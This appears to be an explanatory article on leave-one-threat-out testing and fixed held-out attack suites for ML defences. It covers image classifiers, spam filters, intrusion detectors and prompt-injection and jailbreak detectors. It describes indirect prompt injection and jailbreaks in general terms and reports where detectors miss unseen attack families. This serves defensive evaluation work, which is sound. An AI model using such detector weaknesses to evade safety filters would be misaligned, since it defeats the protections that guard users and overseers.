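# Leave-one-threat-out testing and the reuse of held-out attack suites

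## Why defences are tested on attacks they were not trained on

Leave-one-threat-out testing evaluates machine-learning systems that have to withstand deliberate attack. Researchers sort known attacks into kinds, build a defence using every kind except one, and measure how it performs against the kind they left out. They repeat this, rebuilding the defence each time, until every kind has been left out once. In a related practice, researchers permanently set aside one collection of attacks so that many teams can test their defences against it over the years. Attackers keep inventing methods, and nobody can test against a method that does not exist yet, so both practices use the nearest substitute, which is a known attack that played no part in building the defence.

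### Attacks and defences

An attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model misbehave. Some attackers tamper with the training data, and others try to extract private information from a finished model. Leave-one-threat-out tests mostly concern attacks on a model already in use, where the attacker controls the model's inputs.

In the classic attack on an image classifier, an attacker alters a picture slightly, so that a person still sees the same thing but the classifier gives a different answer. Such an altered input is usually called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that vision software took for speed-limit signs, and researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

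Attackers of large language models use text. These models receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and whoever controls the page has hidden a sentence in it telling the assistant to do something else, the model may follow that sentence. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt intended to get round the developer's restrictions on the model's answers.

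In network security, the word "attack" has the older and plainer meaning of hostile traffic, which an intrusion detector has to pick out from ordinary traffic.

A defence is a model, training method or filter built to withstand or detect attacks. The best-known training method is adversarial training. Developers attack the model during training, give the altered inputs that fool it (adversarial examples) their correct labels, and train on them. They repeat this as the model changes, because earlier adversarial examples may no longer work. Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up against evasion, but they note that it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs and that generating new attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation. They also note that stronger attacks during training produce a more resilient model.

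So the developers have to choose which attacks to train against, and they can only choose from attacks they know how to generate.

### Families, suites and scores

A threat family is a group of attacks that evaluators treat as one kind, based on mechanism, constraint or source. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of image classifiers, groups by constraint. It tests twelve attacks, four under each of three limits on how far the attacker may change the picture. The ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all the changes to the pixels, ℓ2 caps their overall size in the ordinary geometric sense, and ℓ∞ caps the change to any single pixel. Source matters more in the prompt literature. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, takes twelve families from an existing release. Three of them use the same persuasive-paraphrase technique with different text generators, so another evaluator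 could reasonably have counted them as one.

An attack suite is a collection of attacks, usually from several families, that evaluators use together as a test.

Robust accuracy, one of four measurements that recur in the results, is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a method for removing the attacker's changes from an image before classifying it. The method's robust accuracy on a standard set of small images was 65.11% under ℓ1 attacks and 73.57% under ℓ2 attacks, both of which the paper counts as unseen threats. Those figures hold for one permitted size of change, and allowing larger changes could only lower them.

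Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Success is easy to determine for an image classifier, because the label is either right or wrong, but for a jailbreak somebody has to decide whether the model's answer amounted to a breach. Researchers usually leave that decision to an automatic judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges on answers that people had already labelled. Its starting point is that judges may disagree about whether the same answer to the same attack counts as a success. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the judges used are comparable.

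Evaluating a detector requires two numbers. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Recall alone means little, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall.

The false-positive rate matters more than its size suggests, because real attacks are usually rare. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, worked this through for a text-message spam filter with a recall of 98.66% and a false-positive rate of 0.82%. If π is the share of spam in the traffic, the share of flagged messages that really are spam (the precision) is

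precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

When half of all messages are spam, precision is 99.18%. When 5% are spam, it falls to 86.36%, so roughly one flag in seven is a false alarm. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the same formula gives a precision of about 11%, which means nearly nine flags in ten would be false. Test sets are often half attacks and half harmless inputs, so a detector that looks excellent on one can still produce mostly false alarms in deployment.

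Small test sets can also miss rare false positives. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families it had not trained on, with no false positives. Each test used about 2,000 items, half of them harmless. Zero errors in about a thousand harmless items is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to roughly 0.3%, which would be low enough for many purposes.

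### Why an ordinary test set is not enough

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set. They use the validation set to make choices that fitting does not settle, such as how long to train or how suspicious an input must look before the filter flags it. They keep the test set out of both steps, so the score on it estimates how the finished model will do on new data. The prompt-leakage study just mentioned used 70% of its harmless prompts for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

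The test set has to resemble the data the model will meet later. If a team collects ten thousand examples of five attacks, shuffles them and sets a tenth aside for testing, the test set holds new examples of the same five attacks. A high score shows that the defence did not merely memorise its training examples, but it does not show how well the defence would handle a sixth attack.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, put this in formal terms. They describe an attacker by a rule that assigns to each input x the set N(x) of altered versions the attacker may present. The risk of a model f against that attacker is its average loss when the attacker always picks the worst version:

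risk = average over (x, y) of the maximum, over x′ in N(x), of loss(f(x′), y),

where y is the correct label and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Call the attacker that the developers trained against S (the source) and the attacker who actually turns up T (the target). The developers can measure the training risk on S. What they care about is the risk on T, and the difference between the two splits into two parts:

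risk on T − training risk on S = (risk on T − risk on S) + (risk on S − training risk on S).

An ordinary test set estimates the risk on S, and so it measures the last bracket. It leaves the first bracket untouched.

If S allows every attack that T allows, a low risk on S guarantees a low risk on T, because the developers prepared for a stronger attacker than the one they got. Dai and colleagues use the word "unforeseen" only for the opposite case, where T allows every attack in S and more. The risk on T is then at least as large as the risk on S, but the training data can't be used to tell how much larger. New jailbreak techniques usually fit neither case. They overlap the old ones partly or not at all, so either risk could be larger.

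Defences can do much worse on attacks they were not trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that an image model scored 89.1 on the kind of attack it was trained against but averaged 37.5 on six other kinds. On this scale, 100 is about what training directly against the attack achieves. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports how well a prompt-attack detector separates malicious prompts from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The detector scored 0.997 on an ordinary test set and 0.912 when each source of data in turn was left out of training.

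The spam study shows most clearly where such a gap comes from. Salman and colleagues trained a language model to recognise spam, then trained it further on only two attacks, one that inserts a random letter into a word and one that inserts invisible characters. They kept seven other attacks for testing. For comparison, they trained another copy on all the attacks.

Five of the seven withheld attacks make similar small edits to words, such as deleting a letter, swapping two letters or adding a space. On these, the filter trained on two attacks came within 2.3 percentage points of the filter trained on everything, and it did slightly better on two of the five. The test used about 300 spam messages, so these differences amount to a handful of messages and are best read as no difference.

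A sixth withheld attack swaps ordinary letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. The filter caught 41.3% of these messages before any adversarial training and 79.7% after training on two other attacks, so about one in five still got through. The copy trained on every attack caught 99.5%. The filter trained on two attacks also caught 98.7% of messages with invisible characters, which it had trained against. A team that tested only on its training attacks would have missed the filter's weakness against look-alikes.

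This result comes from one model and one kind of message, and the size of the gap will not carry over to other settings. The pattern is still instructive because Salman and colleagues class invisible characters and look-alike letters together as "imperceptible" attacks, yet training on one did not protect against the other.

Older experience supports the same conclusion. Vassilev and colleagues describe a field with a history of publishing defences tested against fairly weak attackers, which stronger attacks then broke. One research team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented thirteen published defences. Most of those breaks came from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Testing on a withheld attack family is a weaker test, since its attacks are often fixed in advance. But it takes little effort, anyone can repeat it,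 and it catches the simplest failure, a defence that works only on the attacks it was trained on.

### Two questions

If a filter catches 80% of the attacks in a family it was not trained on, that score measures how well the filter handles that family. Whether the score also predicts how well the filter will handle future attacks depends on how the researchers divided attacks into families, how much the withheld family has in common with the others, and whether they kept it out of every step of the work, including the choice of settings.

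Reusing the same withheld attack families can inflate the score. Suppose a team tests a filter for prompt attacks on 200 prompts, all from families the filter has never trained on. The team builds twenty versions with different settings, runs each on the 200 prompts, and publishes the best score. Suppose also that all twenty are equally good and would catch 70% of such attacks in the long run. With only 200 prompts, luck moves each score by about three points either way. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the twenty will score about 76% on average. The team then reports 76% on unseen attacks, which is accurate in the narrow sense that no version trained on any of those prompts.

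The six extra points come from picking the version that scored best. If the versions had really differed, the team would also have learned which settings suit these 200 prompts, but those settings might not suit other attacks. A second team then starts from the published version, tries twenty changes on the same prompts, and keeps the best one. After a few rounds, the attacks have influenced the design of every filter in the table, even though no team has trained on them.

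## How the protocol works and what its score estimates

Leave-one-threat-out testing withholds each attack family in turn, while a fixed design withholds the same suite permanently. Both produce an average over unseen families, which is usually too high as a forecast. A filter that averages 78% on withheld families will usually catch less than 78% of whatever comes next, partly because an average over a handful of families is very rough and partly because of how attackers behave.

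### Two ways to withhold a family

Suppose a team has sorted its attacks into K families, F₁ to F_K. For the rotating design it builds K defences. Defence D₋ₖ learns from every family except Fₖ, and the team then tests it on Fₖ alone. For a detector, the score of that fold is the recall on the withheld family:

rₖ = (attacks in Fₖ that D₋ₖ flags) / (attacks in Fₖ).

The score of the whole protocol is the plain mean of the folds:

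mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K.

The score is recall for a detector and robust accuracy for an image classifier. The team also has to hold a detector's false-positive rate constant, so it resets the alarm threshold on harmless data each time it rebuilds the detector.

The fixed design uses the same mean, but all K scores come from one defence D. The developers of D may train it in any way that doesn't use the suite.

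Rotation requires K rounds of training per defence, multiplied by the number of repeats. For a small detector, this takes little compute. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran a rotating study of four intrusion detectors with five repeats, plus several other experiments, in 76 minutes on one rented graphics card. A large image model under adversarial training needs much more compute, and few teams have enough to do this for a large language model. The fixed design takes little compute to use but a lot to set up. Scoring a new model on the image suite that Kang and colleagues built takes 36 test runs and no adversarial training, but they first had to train models against each attack at a range of strengths to find out what a good score would be.

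The two designs also suit different defences. Rotation works for a training method, or for a detector whose training data the evaluator controls. It can't test a finished commercial model, because nobody can remove an attack family from what the model has already learned. It is also pointless for a defence trained only on harmless data, because every attack is already new to that defence. A fixed suite can score all of these, provided the developers didn't use it during development, which an outsider often can't check.

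Fomin's prompt-attack study held out one dataset at a time instead of one family, which is a different test. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reverses the protocol and trains the jailbreak defence of the same name on one family at a time. With plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks in its training data, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. With plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes together, it rejected 96.58%. The defence apparently detects something that harmful requests have in common, so leaving out a jailbreak technique lowers its rejection rate little. The average could still hide a low rejection rate on one family.

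### What five scores can tell

Suppose a prompt filter is tested in five folds and catches 92, 88, 35, 90 and 85% of the attacks in the withheld families. The mean is 78% and the standard deviation is about 24 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of about 11 points. A 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 30 points, on either side of the mean. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only five scores.

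So the interval runs from 48% to 108%. The upper end is impossible because a catch rate can't exceed 100%, which shows that the textbook formula fits these scores badly, with four of them close together and one far away. The width still reflects real uncertainty about the mean. Without the 35% family, the team would have reported a mean of 89% with an interval of about 5 points either way, and would have had no reason to doubt it.

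Even the wide interval applies only to the average recall over many families of this sort. An interval for the filter's recall on a single new family must be wider, because that family may be easy or hard. The same method then gives 74 points either way, which covers nearly every possible recall.

Collecting more attacks from the same families barely reduces the standard error. If each family has 200 attacks, chance moves each family's score by two to three and a half points, while the families differ from one another by 24. With unlimited attacks in all five families, the standard error would drop from 10.81 points to about 10.75. Ten families with the same spread would reduce it to about 7.6 and narrow the interval to 17 points either way.

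Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the number of attacks per family and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between families. Dividing the total number of attacks by the design effect gives the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative. In the example, ρ is about 0.32, so the design effect is about 64 and the 1,000 attacks are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. Using 10,000 attacks from the same five families would still be equivalent to using about 16.

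Treating the 1,000 pooled attacks as independent, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication, gives a standard error of 1.3 points, about eight times too small. The usual fix is to cluster the standard errors by family, but these are also too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and hardly any attack suite has 50 families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) examines the same problem with clustered test questions and finds that the standard normal-theory intervals fail there.

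The folds aren't independent of each other either. Each of the five filters learns from four families, and any two filters share three of them. If one family happens to teach the filter a lot, it raises the scores of all four folds that train on it. Those four scores would have been lower if the team had never collected that family, but the spread among the five scores shows little of this. In ordinary cross-validation, where the folds are random slices of one dataset, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) attributes the correlation between folds to this kind of overlap. According to *When Is Accuracy Evidence* (2026), averaging K such folds therefore does not generally shrink the uncertainty by the usual factor of √K.

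O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, cite a 2004 proof that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of K-fold cross-validation for every kind of data. They also show that when the data are independent draws from one population, K-fold cross-validation is to a first approximation as precise as any scheme that trains on the same share of the data. Under reasonable conditions, leaving out one item at a time is the most precise K-fold scheme. So the overlap between training sets is a reason to distrust the error bar, but hardly a reason to avoid rotation. These results depend on independent draws from one population, and the main doubt about leave-one-threat-out testing is whether attack families come close to meeting that assumption.

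The score also doesn't measure the filter that the team deploys. The five filters in the example are built only for testing, and their mean describes the training recipe applied to four families. The deployed filter will normally learn from all five families, and nobody has tested it on an unseen one. *Cross-validation* (2021) shows how loose the connection between such a score and a particular model can be. In one of its settings, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the true error of the model fitted to the data at hand was below 1%.

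### A fixed suite for images

Kang and colleagues named their suite ImageNet-UA after ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which they trained their models. It contains six withheld attacks: the ℓ1 attack, elastic warping, distortions in the JPEG compression format, artificial fog, artificial snow, and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. To score a model on one attack, they measure its accuracy at six strengths, add the six figures, divide by the sum that adversarial training against that attack can reach, and multiply by 100. The suite score is the average over all six attacks. They ask developers not to train on these attacks, though nothing enforces this, and encourage them to train on any others.

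They then trained image models against the ℓ∞ attack, the standard one in the field, at increasing strength.

| Strength of ℓ∞ training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score on the ℓ∞ attack | Average score on the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
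| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to strength 4, training against one attack also helps against the others. Beyond strength 8, the score on the trained attack keeps rising for a while, but the average on the withheld attacks falls from about 42 to about 32. A developer who tested only on the ℓ∞ attack would pick strength 16 and not notice that the model had become worse against nearly every other attack. OpenAI, where two of the researchers did part of the work, describes the same pattern for a single pair of attacks, with training against ℓ∞ first raising and then lowering robustness to ℓ1.

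The loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs does not by itself explain the drop in the withheld average. Models trained against the ℓ2 attack lost just as much ordinary accuracy, but their withheld average rose to 50.7 and stayed there. Training against both attacks at once took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

A later, enlarged version of the paper, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, has nineteen attacks. Eight "core" attacks make up the score, and the other eleven are for tuning a defence's settings and evaluating new techniques more fully. This follows the usual division into validation and test data, with whole attacks in place of examples, and gives developers attacks they can legitimately tune on. But an attack used to tune a defence is no longer unseen, so it can't also be used to evaluate that defence on unseen attacks. Fog moved from the scored attacks to the other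 eleven, while JPEG, elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise are still scored, though they had been public since the first version.

A fixed suite can also test models that rotation cannot. The highest score in the enlarged suite's main table, 27.7%, belongs to DINOv2, a large model pre-trained on a huge number of images without labels. A much smaller model with ℓ∞ training scored 10.0%. (These are plain accuracies, so they are not comparable with the scores above.) Rotation could not have tested DINOv2 because its training used no attack family that could be left out.

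### Rotation on text and on network traffic

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, collected ten ways of garbling text, such as dropping vowels, shuffling letters, inserting stray symbols or swapping in look-alike characters. People can still read the text after nearly all of these changes. They applied the changes to the inputs of RoBERTa, a language model widely used at the time, in three tasks: labelling parts of speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and recognising toxic comments. They then measured how much of the lost performance adversarial training recovered.

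When Eger and Benz trained on the same attack that they used in the test, the average gain was 16 points for parts of speech, 20 for sentence pairs and 12 for toxic comments. They call this an unrealistic upper bound, since a defender would have to know the attack in advance. Training on all attacks except the one in the test gave gains of 4, 10 and 9 points, or about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the upper bound. Training on a single different attack gave 1, 3 and 7 points.

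The averages combine folds with very different results. For toxic comments, training on the other attacks recovered up to 29 points against look-alike characters but nothing overall against cutting off the last letter. Eger and Benz found that the attacks fall into groups. Training on typos helps against missing vowels, and the two kinds of letter-shuffling belong together, while respelling words by sound is in a group of its own. A withheld attack is therefore an easier test when the training mix includes similar attacks.

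Zaro applied rotation to the corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of recorded network traffic. Each item is a flow, which is a numerical summary of one connection, and the attacks fall into six families. Zaro compared two tree-based detectors (a random forest and XGBoost) with two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer), all set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic.

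The original plan was to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, with withheld families only as a check. The check failed, and the paper became a report of that failure. The altered attacks change only what an attacker controls, such as packet size and timing, and at most roughly double the value of a typical feature.

| Detector | Known attacks caught (%) | Altered known attacks caught, worst case (%) | Withheld families caught, mean (%) |
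|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9 | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 22.8 |

Detectors that resisted altered attacks mostly did not catch unseen families, with a gap of 24 to 72 points between the two scores. Robustness to altered attacks also did not reliably predict how the detectors ranked on unseen families. Tree-based detectors beat neural ones on both measures, but the random forest and XGBoost were equally robust, and one caught nearly twice as many unseen attacks as the other. An altered attack stays close to the original, while a new family may look like nothing in the training data.

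The gap remained when the data was split by time, and it appeared again on a second dataset. However, Zaro's significance tests treat the five repeats as the sample, so they show that the gap is real for these six families but can't show much about others. With the six families as the sample, as in the prompt filter example, the random forest scores 76% ± 25 points and XGBoost scores 40% ± 48 points.

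The results for individual folds are stranger than the means. Every detector caught nearly all the distributed denial-of-service traffic without having trained on it, plausibly because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service traffic, which looks similar. But the neural networks caught only 4% of the ordinary kind after training on the distributed kind. Sampling luck also affected the results. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of the five repeats and about a quarter in the other three.

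### Reading the mean as a forecast

Using the mean as a forecast for the next unknown attack assumes that attackers do not choose where to strike and that the families in the test resemble a sample of future attacks.

Attackers probably choose their techniques. In the example, an attacker who tries all five will soon notice that one gets through 65% of the time, and will stay with it. Against that attacker the filter's recall is 35%, not 78%. The enlarged ImageNet-UA score also leaves out this choice. For each attack, the simulated attacker searches for the most damaging version of an image, but the score then averages across attacks as if the attacker had picked one at random. DINOv2's 27.7% averages scores ranging from 14.2% on snow to 46.2% on kaleidoscope patterns, and an attacker free to choose would reduce its score to 14.2% or less.

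How freely an attacker can choose among attack families depends on the setting. Somebody who wants to knock a server offline gains nothing from a port scan, even one that would evade the detector. Jailbreaks are closer to interchangeable, since they all aim at the same forbidden answer. The experiments in *Beyond AUROC* show that changing a jailbreak detector's reference examples to cover one family better can lower its recall on others, so a team that improves detection of its 35% family may weaken detection of another. The paper recommends reporting recall for each family separately, at a low false-positive rate, which at least shows where the detector is weak.

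The lowest score isn't a reliable lower bound either. If a sixth family were drawn from the same source as the five, it would have about a one in six chance of scoring below all of them. A team would need nineteen families to reduce that chance to one in twenty.

Researchers choose the attack families in a suite rather than sampling them from future attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues define robustness to unforeseen attacks as accuracy under a distribution of adversaries. That is the right idea for a forecast, but their distribution gives equal weight to eight attacks, which they chose for diversity and effectiveness. Attackers will not follow those weights. New attacks may well be mostly variations on old ones, in which case a deliberately varied suite is too pessimistic. Or the next attack may use a mechanism that no suite contains.

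The choice of weights alone can change a score substantially. XGBoost's average detection rate on unseen attacks was 40.2% when Zaro weighted every family equally and 70.0% when Zaro weighted each family by its number of test flows. The second figure is higher because the two denial-of-service families are large and easy for XGBoost to detect. Both averages are correct, but the first applies if future attack flows are spread evenly across families, and the second applies if they match the test set's proportions.

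A small spread between folds is weak evidence that a detector will catch new kinds of attack. The prompt-leakage detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* scored 100, 99.9, 100 and 100% on its four withheld families, and the formula gives an interval of less than a tenth of a point either way. But that interval reflects only those four families. If all four leave the same traces in a prompt, the detector will pass every fold and may still miss a fifth kind of attack completely.

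Even a known family's score can change greatly between datasets, which is the most awkward evidence against the premise. Zaro's second dataset was recorded separately but uses the same six family names. XGBoost caught 4% of the unseen brute-force traffic (automated password guessing) in the first dataset and 100% in the second. For botnet traffic the figures were 21% and almost 100%, though the 21% comes from only 221 test flows in each repeat. Zaro kept the detector and the cleaning steps the same, so the difference must come from the recorded traffic, including that of the other five families.

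## What counts as a different threat family

Zaro's two recordings of network traffic share six family names, but these are only labels that somebody chose. Evaluators could group the same attacks differently, which would produce different folds and usually a different score.

Fomin's study of malicious-prompt detectors used the same prompts and type of classifier throughout, but the results varied with how the prompts were split. The AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one) was 0.996 with a random split, 0.912 with one source dataset withheld at a time, and about 0.88 with a whole category of attack withheld.

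### Four ways to draw the boundary

Evaluators can group attacks by mechanism, putting those that work the same way in one family. This suits a defence meant to block a particular mechanism, but someone has to decide how similar two attacks must be to share a family. For example, Salman and colleagues' two "imperceptible" attacks were less alike than their shared label suggests.

Grouping by constraint is more exact, because a limit on how far the attacker may change an input has a mathematical definition. The limits can overlap, though. For any change δ to an input made of d numbers,

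‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞.

A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture has d = 3,072, and √d is about 55. A developer who trained against every ℓ2 change up to size 55ε has therefore also trained against every ℓ∞ change up to size ε, so withholding the ℓ∞ family would test very little. The evaluator has to compare the sizes of the constraints as well as their names. This comparison hardly works for prompts, because an attacker can usually write anything.

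Grouping threats by the attacker's goal often matches what commercial filters are built to catch. Fomin ran several of these filters on the same prompts. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful content, caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector caught all the attempts to extract a password but none of the harmful requests.

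Goals can also differ within one dataset. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) divided the attacks in BIPIA, a public collection of instructions hidden in documents such as emails and tables, into two groups. In one group, the hidden instruction inserts a scam or misinformation, and in the other it makes the model do something odd but not harmful in itself, such as answering in emoji or in another language. Both groups used the same pool of documents, with the instruction always at the end. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and then kept it fixed.

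The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, another Meta filter, missed 22% of the 60 harmful instructions and 69% of the 150 that were odd. An evaluator who treated BIPIA as one family would have reported that it missed 56%. ProtectAI's detector missed 65% of one group and 69% of the other, so the division made almost no difference. A boundary can therefore matter a great deal for one defence and hardly at all for another, and an evaluator can only find out by testing.

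Grouping by source needs the least judgement, because every dataset already has a name. But a new dataset may differ in more than the kind of attack it contains. It also has its own formatting, reflects its collectors' habits, and may be in another language, so we can't tell from a low score which of these caused the detector to fail.

The four definitions disagree about some fairly common pairs of attacks:

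| Pair of attacks | By mechanism | By constraint | By goal | By source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One optimiser under an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ limit | same | different | same | usually same |
| One jailbreak technique in two wordings | same | no fixed limit | same | often different |
| Two password-extraction datasets with one template | much the same | no fixed limit | same | different |
| Scam and emoji instructions hidden in the same emails | same | no fixed limit | different | same |

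### One optimiser, two constraints

The best evidence on the first pair comes from malware detection. Some malware finds the server that controls it by generating thousands of domain names, of which the criminals register a few. Classifiers are trained to tell these names from ordinary ones. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, built 32 attacks that alter generated names until the classifier labels them as ordinary. Thirty of the attacks combine one of five optimisers with one of six ways of turning its numerical output into a valid name. The other two edit characters directly.

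They then trained classifiers against every attack except those that used one ingredient, and repeated this for each of the thirteen ingredients. They chose not to withhold single combinations, because both halves of a withheld combination would still have been in training. This makes sense if a new attack is likely to contain a new ingredient, but if new attacks mostly recombine old techniques, withholding combinations would be a more realistic test.

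Two of the optimisers are projected gradient descent under different limits. This procedure moves the input step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error, and pulls it back whenever it crosses the limit. Drichel and colleagues ran it with an ℓ2 limit and with an ℓ∞ limit, and withheld each version separately. On the first of their five data splits, for which they report full results, withholding the ℓ2 version raised the classifier's miss rate on ℓ2 attacks by 11 to 18 percentage points, depending on how the attack turned numbers back into names. Withholding the ℓ∞ version changed the miss rates on ℓ∞ attacks by between −6 and +4 points.

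The inequality above suggests a reason. The classifier represents a name as up to 63 characters of 128 numbers each, or 8,064 numbers in all. During training, the ℓ2 limit varied up to √8,064 and the ℓ∞ limit up to 1, so the ℓ2 attack at its largest limit was allowed every change that the ℓ∞ attack was allowed, and some that it was not. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the optimiser may not find every permitted change. But the explanation fits the definition in Dai and colleagues, under which an attack is unforeseen only if it can do something that the training attacks could not.

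In the first split, leaving out the ℓ∞ version also made the classifier far better at resisting two related attacks, both adapted from AutoAttack, a standard test. With one way of producing names, its miss rate fell from 80% to 29% for one attack and from 77% to 30% for the other. This looks like a mistake, since read naively it would mean that training against the ℓ∞ attack does harm.

Drichel and colleagues checked the other splits and found the effect in only two of the five. In the other three, the classifier trained on everything was about as robust as the one trained without the ℓ∞ attack. They think that training settled into one of two different solutions, and that training on all the attacks happened to reach the worse one in the first two splits. Another result also varied between splits. Leaving out one way of producing names raised the miss rate for one attack from 34% to 97%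 in the first split, but none of the other four splits showed such a large drop in robustness. With a single training run per fold, the team could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which attacks belong together.

The team also tested its classifiers on four collections of evasive names that other researchers had published and that it had not used in training. For two of the collections, training against all 32 attacks barely changed the miss rate, which stayed at 74% for one and rose from 79% to 80% for the other. A third collection came from MaskDGA, an attack the team had also reimplemented. Withholding the team's version from training raised the miss rate on the published names from 48% to 71%. Grouping by source would have made the published names a new family, even though training had included another version of the same attack.

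### New wording and shared templates

Rewording a known jailbreak keeps its technique and goal, though the dataset may well be different. The three persuasive-paraphrase families in *Beyond AUROC* are an example. If an evaluator counts them separately, withholding one leaves the other two in training, which tests whether a defence copes with new wording. Testing whether it copes with a new technique requires withholding all three together.

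There is little direct evidence on rewording alone, but some comparisons come close. AdvBench and HarmBench, two datasets in Fomin's study, consist of harmful requests, and Fomin's detector caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when each was withheld. The requests differ in content as well as wording, so rewording can't be the whole explanation. Biswas kept the words the same and changed the surrounding text. ProtectAI's detector gave a set of instructions an average attack score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside a document. In a separate test with 600 characters of surrounding text, the score was 0.007 if the text was a coherent document and 0.600 if it was meaningless padding, so length was not the cause. Image researchers have a similar difficulty when the distortions in their training data resemble those in the test.

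Two datasets built from one template are the easiest case to settle. Mosscap and Gandalf consist entirely of attempts to make a model reveal a secret password, and in Fomin's study both start with an identical instruction to keep the password secret. A detector trained on one could score perfectly on the other just by flagging that instruction. Fomin merged them, adding Gandalf's 114 prompts to Mosscap's 10,000, which turned 18 datasets into 17 folds. The detector caught 79.4% of the merged set when it was withheld from training, and was right 99.5% of the time on an ordinary test set from the same sources.

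### Withholding whole datasets

Fomin's 17 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Six datasets contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text, such as office emails and general questions, and six contain both. The detector is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to produce a score. Its inputs are the numbers inside a language model at the end of the user's message. In each fold Fomin trained it on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one. (This is leave-one-dataset-out testing, and the same idea is common in research on models that must work in new environments.)

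Fomin repeated the comparison with four language models from three developers:

| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, datasets withheld | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For the smallest model, the two printed AUCs differ by 16.9 points. Ordinary cross-validation did not distinguish these models, while withholding datasets separated them by up to nine points. Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by its accuracy on the withheld datasets, which favours the withheld scores. The true gaps between ordinary and withheld scores are therefore more likely to be larger than smaller.

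Results vary across folds much more than the averages suggest. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on a set of harmless questions. Among the six datasets with official test sets, which allow a direct comparison, the loss from withholding the dataset was 1.2 points for one and 25.4 for another. A detector's weaknesses also depended on the underlying model. The Llama-based detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the malicious instruction arrives in the output of a software tool, while the detector based on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

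Part of the fall in AUC may be due to how Fomin calculated it. The 0.912 figure pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, and those scores don't share a scale. The best alarm threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. But pooling can't explain the whole fall, because it doesn't affect the AUC within a single dataset. Among withheld datasets that contain both classes, that AUC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

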